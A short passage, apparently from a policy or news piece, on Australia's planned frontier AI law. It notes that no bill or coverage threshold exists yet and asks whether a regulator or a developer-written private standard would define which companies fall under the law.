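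Australia hasn't yet published a bill, a starting date or the threshold that would bring a company or model under the law. It describes frontier AI only as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Legislators still have to decide who will turn that phrase into a measurable threshold. They could give the job to the regulator or cite a private standard. If they cited a private standard, the developers who helped write it would also have helped decide which companies the law covers.
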